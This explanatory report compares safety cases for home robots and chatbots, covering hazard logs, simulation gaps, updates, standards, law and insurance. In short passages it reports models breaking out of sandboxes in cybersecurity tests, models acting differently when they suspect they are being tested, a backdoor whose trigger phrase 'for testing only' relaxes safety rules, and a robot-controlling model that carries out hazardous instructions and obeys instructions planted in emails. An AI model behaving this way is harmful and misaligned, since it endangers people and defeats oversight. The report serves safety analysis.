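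Developers often release models in stages. OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer work, and monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools for signs of misalignment, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

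A chatbot's maker can correct it quickly after release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and in early testing its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company says the filters are as robust as before. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead. A maker can also withdraw a model from all users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both unavailable when Simula published *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian review of how far outsiders can verify system cards.

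None of this proves that the models are safe, and the companies acknowledge that. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". It raised the rating to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and released the model anyway. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

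### What goes into a robot's safety case

A robot's safety case starts with a narrower claim. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, follow a robot through its whole life, from research to retirement. (They are not the team behind the textured ball.) They want each design step to produce a document that the next one builds on:

1. The operating domain states where the robot will work, for whom and under what conditions. "A home" is too vague. "Carrying food on one floor of a flat where a two-year-old lives" is specific enough to test.
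2. The hazard analysis lists what could hurt someone in that domain.
3. The safety architecture assigns controls to those hazards.
4. The verification plan turns every requirement into a test that somebody can run.

Engineers usually keep the results in a hazard log, a table that lists each hazard with its controls, tests and remaining risk. A maker could borrow the structure of *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of household robots' judgement. It links each kind of hazard to its causes, each cause to a robot action that may trigger it, and each action to the object properties that make it dangerous.

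To decide which hazards matter most, Yang and colleagues suggest a simple estimate:

risk = f × p × (1 − a) × L

Here, f is how often someone is exposed, p is the chance that something goes wrong during the exposure, a is the chance that the person can avoid the harm, and L is how bad the harm would be. A better policy mainly reduces p. Rearranging the room can reduce f, and slowing the robot can reduce L. The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs, and multiplying rough scores such as "3 out of 5" does not produce a probability.

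Once the log is complete, the maker should look for serious hazards that only the learned policy controls. For each one, the maker should either add a control outside the policy or exclude the task.

### Carrying hot soup past a toddler

Suppose a wheeled robot carries a bowl of soup from the hob to the table once a day in a home with a two-year-old. The entry in the hazard log might look like this:

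| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Cause | The robot tips or drops the bowl, brakes too hard, or the child bumps into it |
| Severity | Serious scald, possibly to the face |
| Prevention | Soup cooled to 50 °C, a latched lid, a top speed of 0.3 m/s |
| Detector | Camera plus a separate distance sensor near the floor, both active for the whole trip |
| Fallback | Gentle stop with the bowl held level and high, and a call for an adult |
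| Test | Staged approaches by a child-sized dummy, with lukewarm dyed water in the bowl |
| Reopened by | Any spill or missed child, a new bowl, a knock to a sensor, a software update, or the child growing taller |

The best control is to serve the soup at a lower temperature. Water at 60 °C can seriously burn an adult's skin in about five seconds, and a toddler's even faster. At 50 °C a serious burn usually takes minutes for an adult, so a parent has some time to get wet clothes off. The family may not like lukewarm soup, so the lid matters too.

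Stopping can cause the very spill it is meant to prevent. When the robot brakes at a rate b, the surface of the soup tilts, and in a bowl of width w it rises at the front edge by

rise = (w/2) × (b/g)

where g is 9.81 m/s². In a bowl 16 cm wide, braking at 2 m/s² gives a rise of 1.6 cm. Sudden braking also makes the soup slosh, which can roughly double the rise to 3.3 cm. Without a lid, soup that started 3 cm below the rim would spill over the front, towards the child. Braking at 1 m/s² halves the rise, and at 0.3 m/s it adds only about 2 cm to the stopping distance.

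Kneeling, the usual fallback for a two-legged robot, would also be a poor choice here. It prevents a fall but brings the bowl down to the height of a toddler's face. Stopping doesn't make a wheeled robot safe either, because the child can still pull on its arm. The robot should therefore call an adult and, once the child has moved away, put the bowl at the back of a worktop.

The detector has to keep scanning throughout the trip, because the child can walk in after the robot has lifted the bowl. The bowl may also block the camera's view of the floor just ahead. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models detect unsafe household actions as they happen, and names slow perception as one source of dangerous errors. Such a model could warn that the bowl is too full, but the robot needs something faster to detect a running child.

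The detector also needs a second sensor that does not share the camera's faults. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a knock shifts a robot's camera, and both the planner and the collision monitor misjudge where an obstacle is. The robot should tug the lid to check it, because Tsai and colleagues warn against accepting a safety-critical fact merely because a model rates it plausible.

The risk estimate shows how much each control could contribute. Suppose 10,000 homes each have one soup trip a day, the toddler comes within reach on 10% of trips, the robot spills on one trip in 1,000, and the child fails to get out of the way 90% of the time. Without a detector or a lid, that gives

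3,650,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 330 scalds a year

A detector that misses one approach in 100 would reduce this to about three a year. A lid that holds in 99 of 100 spills would reduce it further, to about one scald in 30 years. These figures again assume that the failures are independent, but an overfilled bowl could both spill more easily and stop the lid from latching.

To support the figure for the detector, a tester could stage 300 approaches without a miss, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%. This works only if the approaches are independent, and 20 approaches on the same morning share the same light, sensor calibration and dummy. Yang and colleagues adjust for this with

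n(effective) = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per session and ρ measures how similar the runs in a session are. With 15 sessions of 20 runs and ρ at 0.1, the 300 runs are worth only about 103, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. That would triple the estimated number of scalds. The tester would learn more from extra mornings and extra kitchens than from extra runs on the same day.

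Even with these controls, the robot may still depend on the learned policy alone for the serious decision of whether the bowl holds hot liquid. If the policy mistakes a full pan of stock for an empty one, the robot never applies the soup rules. A simple remedy is to treat every container from the hob as hot and full until a temperature sensor and the weight in the robot's hand show otherwise. The log would still list some remaining risk, such as a detector miss on the same trip as a broken latch. If that risk is too high, the maker can keep the robot away from hot things, as 1X does.

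### Comparing the two cases

Chatbots now act through software, so they can make permanent mistakes, which people often associate only with robots. OpenAI tests Astra for unauthorised transactions and data loss, and nobody can recall a confidential file once strangers have copied it. Many robot mistakes, such as putting a cup in the wrong cupboard, are easy to undo.

Robots and chatbots differ more clearly in how much time there is to intervene. A bank can hold a chatbot's payment for an hour until a person approves it. A robot can ask before it lifts a bowl of soup, but nobody can pause the bowl once it is falling. Yang and colleagues point out that a filter can catch harmful text before anyone sees it, while a robot can apply a harmful force before anyone reviews it. An extra tenth of a second of computing also increases the distance a robot must keep from people, but would hardly be noticeable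 in a chatbot.

Both chatbots and robots can hurt people who never agreed to use them. A chatbot that breaks into a company's computers, for example, harms the company's customers. But a chatbot maker has more control over who is exposed during a limited release. Anthropic can vet an organisation before giving it access to Mythos. A robot maker can vet a household, but not the neighbour's child who comes to play, so the robot's safety case has to cover visitors from the start.

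A robot's test results also depend on its body and surroundings. A company can copy a chatbot exactly, but each robot has its own calibration and sensors, so its results hold for that particular machine. Sensors drift and joints wear, often without visible signs, so the evidence gets weaker even if the software never changes. The same robot may also do worse in another flat with a darker hallway.

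Chatbot tests have the advantage of resembling real use, since both consist of text, but this advantage may be shrinking. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the recent Claude models that most often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Robots that use language models also inherit their weaknesses, including backdoors. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a language model trained on tampered text relaxes its safety rules whenever its input contains a phrase such as "for testing only". Someone could add the phrase to an ordinary chore request.

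A model's good behaviour as a chatbot, however, does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs that control machines, describes a test of GPT-6 Astra on a small physical arm. When the researcher showed Astra the starting images and asked whether it would follow 15 hazardous instructions, it declined all of them. When it controlled the arm's joints, it refused none and completed the harm in four. In ArmedAgent, another study in the survey, GPT-6 models controlled an arm and sometimes encountered malicious instructions in digital sources such as emails. Those attacks succeeded 82% to 91% of the time, although OpenAI describes Astra as much more resistant to planted instructions than its predecessor.

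A robot maker can use its planner's system card as evidence about the planner's answers, but the maker needs its own tests of what the robot does.

### How well simulation predicts real failures

Testers can't let a robot pour hot soup near real toddlers, so a robot's safety case depends heavily on simulation and dummies. Li, Luo and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot, and they describe three cases in which researchers did measure this.

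| System | Evidence beforehand | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| ReSkill, on eight tasks | 72 of 80 trials succeeded in simulation | 62 of 80 succeeded |
| Agentic RSR | 10 tasks solved in simulation | 8 of the 10 solved |
| Controller for a robotic endoscope | Replayed recordings seemed to support it | 0 of 16 insertions completed |

ReSkill's success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 78% on a real robot, and its failures rose from 8 to 18. A maker relying on the simulation would have expected fewer than half of the failures that occurred. The endoscope controller did much worse, with every attempt ending in an emergency stop. After people labelled the outcomes of real attempts and an AI agent revised the program, successful insertions rose from 2 to 17 out of 21.

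A failure in simulation is often more informative than a success. In a test of robot policies trained in four simulators, the policies from one simulator succeeded in at most two of ten real trials per task, while the others succeeded in four to nine. The weak policies had already done badly in simulation, succeeding at most 22% of the time on three of the four tasks, so a cautious developer would not have put them on a robot.

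Simulators can also count failures as successes. An audit of seven simulators found 22 bugs, and one simulator counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in the bin. After the auditors made corrections, one method's score on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. Using a vision-language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. The best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

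There is less evidence that learned world models, which predict what will happen next from examples, can predict real failures. They could help simulate things that are hard to program, such as how soup moves in a bowl. But Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce realistic video can show, with high confidence, an object appearing in the gripper without any contact. It might produce an equally convincing video of a bowl arriving level at the table even if the real robot would spill it. Models that also track forces and motion reportedly make fewer of these errors.

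Yang and colleagues want developers to publish the gap between simulation and reality,

gap = |success rate in simulation − success rate on the robot|

together with its uncertainty, and to give it for the worst condition as well as on average. For the soup, a maker would want the same comparison for spills and missed children. An average success rate could match well even if the simulator never reproduced the one lid that leaks.

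### What an update does to earlier evidence

How much of the earlier evidence remains valid after a software update depends on what the update changes. If only the policy changes, results for the lid, the strength of the motors and a separate safety controller mostly still hold. Results for the policy itself may not, because it is usually one large network, and training it to fold towels can change how it carries soup.

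A maker can avoid this by freezing the software. Hours of use in homes then keep adding up for a single version, but the robot also keeps its known faults, including any security flaws. Even with frozen software, sensors still drift and the children in the home still grow.

Retesting only what changed takes less work, and chatbot makers do something similar. Anthropic presents the alignment case for each new model as a set of changes to the previous model's case. For Mythos 5.2, it treated five of its eight main claims as unchanged and judged that the other three still held despite the model's greater capabilities, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that a company can dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds.

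The same could happen with robots, because small changes are so hard to detect. To tell two failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

trials. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 350 trials per version. If an update raises the rate of spills from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1.1 in 1,000, detecting it takes about 1.6 million trips per version. Ten such updates in a row would multiply the rate by 2.6. A maker should therefore compare each version with the one that it originally tested in full, as well as with the last one.

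A staged release is the best way to catch larger mistakes. Suppose the maker sends an update to 100 homes for 30 days, and each robot carries soup once a day, for a total of 3,000 trips. At the old rate, the maker would expect three spills. If the update made spills ten times as common, there would be about 30, and the maker could stop the rollout. Scalds are too rare to reveal the problem at this stage, so the robots have to report every spill, even when no child is in the room.

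The maker can also stage the release by task, much as chatbot makers restrict their models' riskiest abilities. The new version could carry cold dishes first, then hot soup in homes without small children. If something goes wrong, returning to the old version is harder than with a chatbot because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the old software must still suit the current hardware. If a technician has replaced the wrist camera since the update, the old version may never have worked with the new camera.

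## Standards, law and liability

A robot maker's safety case has little effect until a regulator, court or insurer accepts it. Each will probably first ask which standards the robot meets. As of December 2026, no finished standard specifically covers two-legged robots in homes.

### What a standard does

A standard is a technical document agreed by a committee, usually of engineers from companies, laboratories and public bodies. Makers are normally free to ignore it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, says they have to comply in practice because customers and regulators ask for certificates, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

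Law can give a standard more force. The European Union (EU) writes broad safety requirements into its laws and leaves the details to standards bodies. If the European Commission then lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must accept that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A maker can ignore the standard, but then has to prove in some other way that its robot meets the law.

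The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard has no requirement about mixing cleaning products, following it does not show that a robot won't mix bleach and ammonia.

China has both voluntary and mandatory national standards. According to IT之家, a voluntary standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation refers to it. In an American court, following a standard helps a manufacturer's defence but rarely decides the case.

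### Three standards and where they stop

ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots that serve people outside factories. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers "mobile servant robots". ISO registered its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval in July 2025. The replacement was still a final draft in June 2026, and ISO does not seem to have published it.

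ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft circulated for comment, no longer covers robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection. It applies to a robot with several uses if any of them is in scope, so it would cover NEO even though NEO also vacuums. Ordinary robot vacuum cleaners have their own standard.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is working on IEC 63682, a standard for indoor household robots. The draft was out for vote in mid-2026, and Germany accepted objections until 15 July, according to VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026). The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, covered ordinary appliances that gain some autonomy and excluded robots under ISO 13482. If the final text keeps that exclusion, most home humanoids will probably fall under ISO 13482.

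ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, addresses the distinctive hazard of NEO and the G1, which fall over without power. BSI says the project began because no ISO safety standard covered balancing robots in industry. The standard, which was a committee draft in June, applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard.

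| Standard | Where it applies | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, new edition | Homes and non-industrial workplaces | Final draft |
| IEC 63682 | Indoors in homes, for appliances with robotic functions | Draft out for vote |
| ISO 25785-1 | Workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft |

### Home hazards without a test

ISO (2020) published test methods for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. The table compares them with the hazards of a home robot.

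| Hazard | Closest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits or squeezes someone | Collision and contact force | The maker chooses the test settings |
| It loses power and falls on someone | Stability on slopes, steps and gaps | The fall itself |
| The operator's connection drops | Loss of signal from a wireless control | Whether the robot can put down a hot pan unaided |
| The policy makes a mistake in an unfamiliar kitchen | Object identification | What the robot does with the object |
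| An action is harmful in context | None | Everything |
| Someone uses a jailbreak or a printed patch | None | Everything |
| An update makes the robot worse | None | Everything |

Object identification is the only test listed for the reliability of autonomous decisions. A robot could pass it by recognising bleach and ammonia, yet still mix them and produce toxic gas.

The methods are guidance, so a maker can add its own tests after assessing the risks. ISO warned that laboratories had not tried the methods widely and that there were too few test facilities to compare their results.

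The new edition may narrow some of these gaps. The draft has a clause on checking autonomous decisions, but it covers such decisions in about one page, compared with about eight for robot motion. It also uses figures from existing standards for how fast people approach a machine, and a footnote requires makers to consider whether those figures suit children and elderly people. IEC 63682 belongs to a family of standards that deals mainly with electric shock, fire and moving parts, so it seems unlikely to add tests for judgement or adversarial attacks.

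Other household standards don't help much either. For example, iTeh Standards' *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* describes a published standard for wheeled floor robots that explicitly excludes safety.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 misses the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on how a robot and a person change each other's behaviour, so it can't be measured by testing the robot alone. For example, if a robot has always waited for a grandmother at the kitchen door, she may stop looking before she walks through, and one day the robot may not wait. A collision test with a dummy would not reveal this risk, because a dummy does not learn to trust the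 robot.

Lee also objects that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically included in the groups that write the standard. He asks whose way of walking counts as normal and who decides which risks are acceptable.

Lee is right that the standard has no binding test for such hazards. The article's introduction goes further and says that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods. That seems too strong for physical hazards, because the 2024 draft has mandatory performance requirements for safety functions, and most of its main hazard sections end with a part on verification. Enforcement is also normally left to the law. Lee does not say how to test the relationship. Researchers could have older people live with a robot for several weeks and record how often they stop watching it, but no one yet knows what result should count as safe. ISO's committee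 does not seem to have replied to him in public.

### China's nine mandatory standards

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. One covers ethics, and the other eight cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine, according to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

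None of the nine texts is in force, and drafting is only planned. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives a drafting period of 18 months, so the texts should be ready around mid-2028 if work starts promptly.

The ministry has so far said most about the ethics standard. A humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is on. It could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally, and users could switch off its emotional mode with one touch. They would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. The robot would also need consent to collect data, automatic protection in private settings and encrypted storage for biometric data. Scrapping a robot would have to include permanently erasing all its data.

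The rule on contact could be hard to apply in care work. A robot that helps someone out of the bath touches them in ways most people would call intimate. Asking for confirmation every time might be tiresome, or dangerous if the person is slipping.

The standards on mechanical safety and data recording probably matter more for injuries. After a Unitree robot kicked a girl in the face in Xiangyang, her family said nobody had given them the operating logs. A mandatory recorder would help in such a case if the family had a right to see the data.

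Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot are among the manufacturers helping to draft the ethics standard, alongside public bodies and universities. Manufacturers know best what their robots can do, but they have an interest in rules their robots already meet.

The plan is separate from the Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence Standardization framework (HEIS 2026), which a technical committee under the ministry released on 28 February. More than 120 institutions helped develop the framework, which sorts standards into six groups, from basic terms and computing to safety and ethics (Xinhua, *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI*, 2026). It sets out the standards the industry needs but does not seem to oblige makers to do anything. In August, the ministry followed it with a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes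 formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

Another set of draft rules, from November, would give every robot made in China an identity code. A platform launched in May had already assigned codes to about 28,000 humanoids, IT之家 reports.

### What European law requires

Four EU laws matter most for a home robot, and their main duties start on different dates.

| Law | Main duty for the maker | Starts |
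|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people injured by a defective product | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Assess the risks and meet safety requirements before sale | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Design securely and supply free security updates, usually for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
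| AI Act, high-risk AI inside products | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight | 2 August 2028, but not directly for machinery |

**The Machinery Regulation** replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, the maker checks its own product, writes up the evidence and adds the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU law. An independent body must check certain safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This could apply to a learned model that detects people and triggers a protective stop, but it is debatable whether a network counts as self-evolving if the maker trains it once and then freezes it. The policy that moves a robot's arm may need no outside check if it performs no safety function.

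It is also uncertain whether every home robot counts as machinery. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances already covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a humanoid that washes dishes might count as such an appliance. ISO's draft has an annex linking it to the regulation, which suggests that its committee regards service robots as machinery, while IEC 63682 treats household robots as appliances.

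The AI Act has become less important for home robots. Its requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, before the standards companies needed to meet them were ready (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). The member states approved a postponement on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

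Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the same amendment took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament had argued that such products were already heavily regulated, and it wanted the Commission to add any AI requirements to the laws covering each type of product. Home robots that count as machinery will therefore probably get their AI rules through the Machinery Regulation. A companion robot that infers its owner's mood could still face the 2027 deadline, because the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

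The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. It is of limited use with humanoid robots, because people are unlikely to mistake them for humans. A guest might be more interested in whether a remote operator is watching, which falls under data protection law.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** sets a 24-hour reporting deadline that applies only once somebody is exploiting a flaw, so Unitree would not have had to report its Bluetooth flaw that quickly. From December 2027, makers must fix flaws without delay even if nobody has exploited them and, where technically feasible, supply security fixes separately from new features. With separate fixes, a maker could keep a well-tested robot policy in use for years without leaving known security flaws open.

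### American law acts mostly after the sale

The United States has no general approval system for household machines. A company can sell a home robot without first submitting it to a federal agency, unless the robot falls into a special category such as children's products, which need independent tests.

Makers, importers and shops must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The CPSC can order a company to repair, replace or refund a product only after a hearing, so it usually negotiates a voluntary recall. If the danger is imminent, it can go to court.

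Peloton's Tread+ treadmill shows how this works with a powerful home machine. In April 2021, the CPSC warned families to stop using it, but only after dozens of incidents, including a child's death and injuries to others. Peloton called the warning inaccurate, then recalled about 125,000 treadmills within weeks, in May. It later paid a $19 million penalty, partly for reporting the problem too late.

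A robot maker could act faster than Peloton did, because it can repair software remotely and ask owners to stop using certain functions the same day. The CPSC's authority is less clear over a robot like Tau's, which a company owns and brings to the customer's home, because the agency's powers cover products that consumers buy or use.

### One accident under two systems

Suppose a family buys a home robot in February 2027, and it clears the table every evening without touching anyone. In June, the maker installs an update overnight. The next evening, the robot turns from the worktop with a heavy casserole dish and breaks the wrist of a friend sitting at the table.

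If this happens in France, and France has put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by then, the friend can claim against the maker even though she never bought anything from it. She has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless.

Under the 1985 rules, the maker could have argued that the robot was not defective when it was sold. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from an update under the maker's control, or from a failure to supply an update that the robot needed to stay safe.

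Nobody may be able to explain why a neural network with billions of parameters swung the arm so wide. The directive helps the injured person here in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over evidence such as the robot's logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes one if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
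- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect is likely.

The maker can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, although member states may exclude this defence. Following a voluntary standard does not free the maker from liability. If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer. She may also have a claim against the family, because French law makes people responsible for harm done by things in their keeping.

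A robot put on the market before 9 December 2026 still falls under the old rules, so if two identical robots injure people after the same update, the legal results could differ depending on when each robot was put on the market. A lawyer might try to avoid this by arguing that the update is itself a new product, since the directive treats software as a product.

In California, the friend can also sue the maker even though she didn't buy the robot. Strict liability there traditionally depends on a defect that existed when the product left the maker's possession, so her lawyer would probably argue that the update was defective when it was released. The lawyer could also claim that the maker tested the update negligently.

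California courts can judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. Once the friend shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to justify it. The earlier version of the software would be powerful evidence against the maker. It cleared the same table for four months without hurting anyone, which makes it an unusually clear example of a safer design.

The family's contract with the maker may require private arbitration, but it would not normally bind a guest who never agreed to it. The maker may also have to report the accident to the CPSC, whose rules list fractures among serious injuries.

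If a remote operator was steering at the time, the case could be simpler in either place, because the friend would not have to prove a defect in the robot. She could claim instead that the operator was careless and that the employer is responsible. She would still need the logs to prove who or what was in control.

Neither system does much to address small injuries. A bruise is rarely worth a lawsuit, so hundreds of bruises might never lead to a court case, even if they were early signs of a serious fault.

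### What insurers could ask for

Car owners generally have to carry liability insurance, but neither the EU nor the United States has a similar general rule for home robots. The owner's home insurance might cover a guest injured by the robot, depending on its exclusions, and a service like Tau's would need a business policy. No insurer seems to have published its conditions for covering a humanoid in a home.

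Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any here. Suppose a serious injury costs $1 million on average and a robot works two hours a day, or 730 hours a year. If robots cause one serious injury per million hours, the expected cost per robot is

(730/1,000,000) × $1,000,000 = $730 a year

That is about 12% of NEO's subscription price, before the insurer's own costs. At one injury per 190,000 hours, roughly the rate for city driving, it would be about $3,800. At one per 21,700 hours or so, the worst rate consistent with Agility's 65,000 hours, it would be nearly $34,000, more than the price of the robot. The true rate is probably much lower, but an insurer that can't confirm this has reason to charge more or refuse coverage.

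An attack or a bad update is harder to insure because it can injure many people at once. If a fleet of 10,000 robots seriously injures 100 people, the claims come to $100 million, while premiums of $730 per robot bring in only $7.3 million a year. An insurer would probably cap what it pays for such events, or exclude them.

Some American insurers are already wary of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for them, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from business liability cover. It is unclear whether the clauses would apply to a model that generates movements instead of text.

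Insurers that do offer cover will probably want staged updates, limits on riskier chores, and records of incidents and software versions. They may also charge less for a robot on wheels. These conditions could affect design sooner than a standard due in 2028, because insurers can change their terms every year.

### Whether rules have delayed sales

Safety rules have so far done little to delay home robots or to help sell them. Tau sends two-legged robots into American homes while the standard for balancing robots in factories is still a draft. Tau and 1X have mostly had problems with their robots' skill and with production, and neither seems to have blamed a safety rule for a delay. Missing standards delayed the AI Act, while the products stayed on sale. Sárosi likewise found that standards lagged behind the technology.

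The people who write standards mostly expect them to help sales. Franklin argues that if countries adopt the same standard, a company can enter several markets without redesigning its robot. The Chinese ministry's August guideline presents common standards as a way to reach large-scale use. Standards could plausibly help, because a hospital or supermarket can ask for a certificate more easily than it can judge a robot's control policy. But Franklin and the ministry both have an interest in saying so. Large companies can also afford certification more easily than a start-up with eight robots.

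Safety rules could delay robot sales in Europe from 2027. If an independent body has to approve a learned person detector, it will need a way to test it, and there is no agreed limit on how often a detector may miss a toddler. Chinese export controls may take effect sooner. Global Times reports that exporters will need licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026 because of the robots' possible military uses. If the controls cover the G1, Tau could have trouble buying more of the robots it adapts.

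In the United States, the threat of lawsuits may matter more than any rule, but it does not affect all robot makers equally. A $5 million verdict equals the sale price of 250 NEOs. A large company would seriously consider that risk before releasing a robot, but a start-up with little money might release it anyway, because it could go bankrupt instead of paying. Injured customers and their guests could then win in court and still collect very little, unless the company had insurance.
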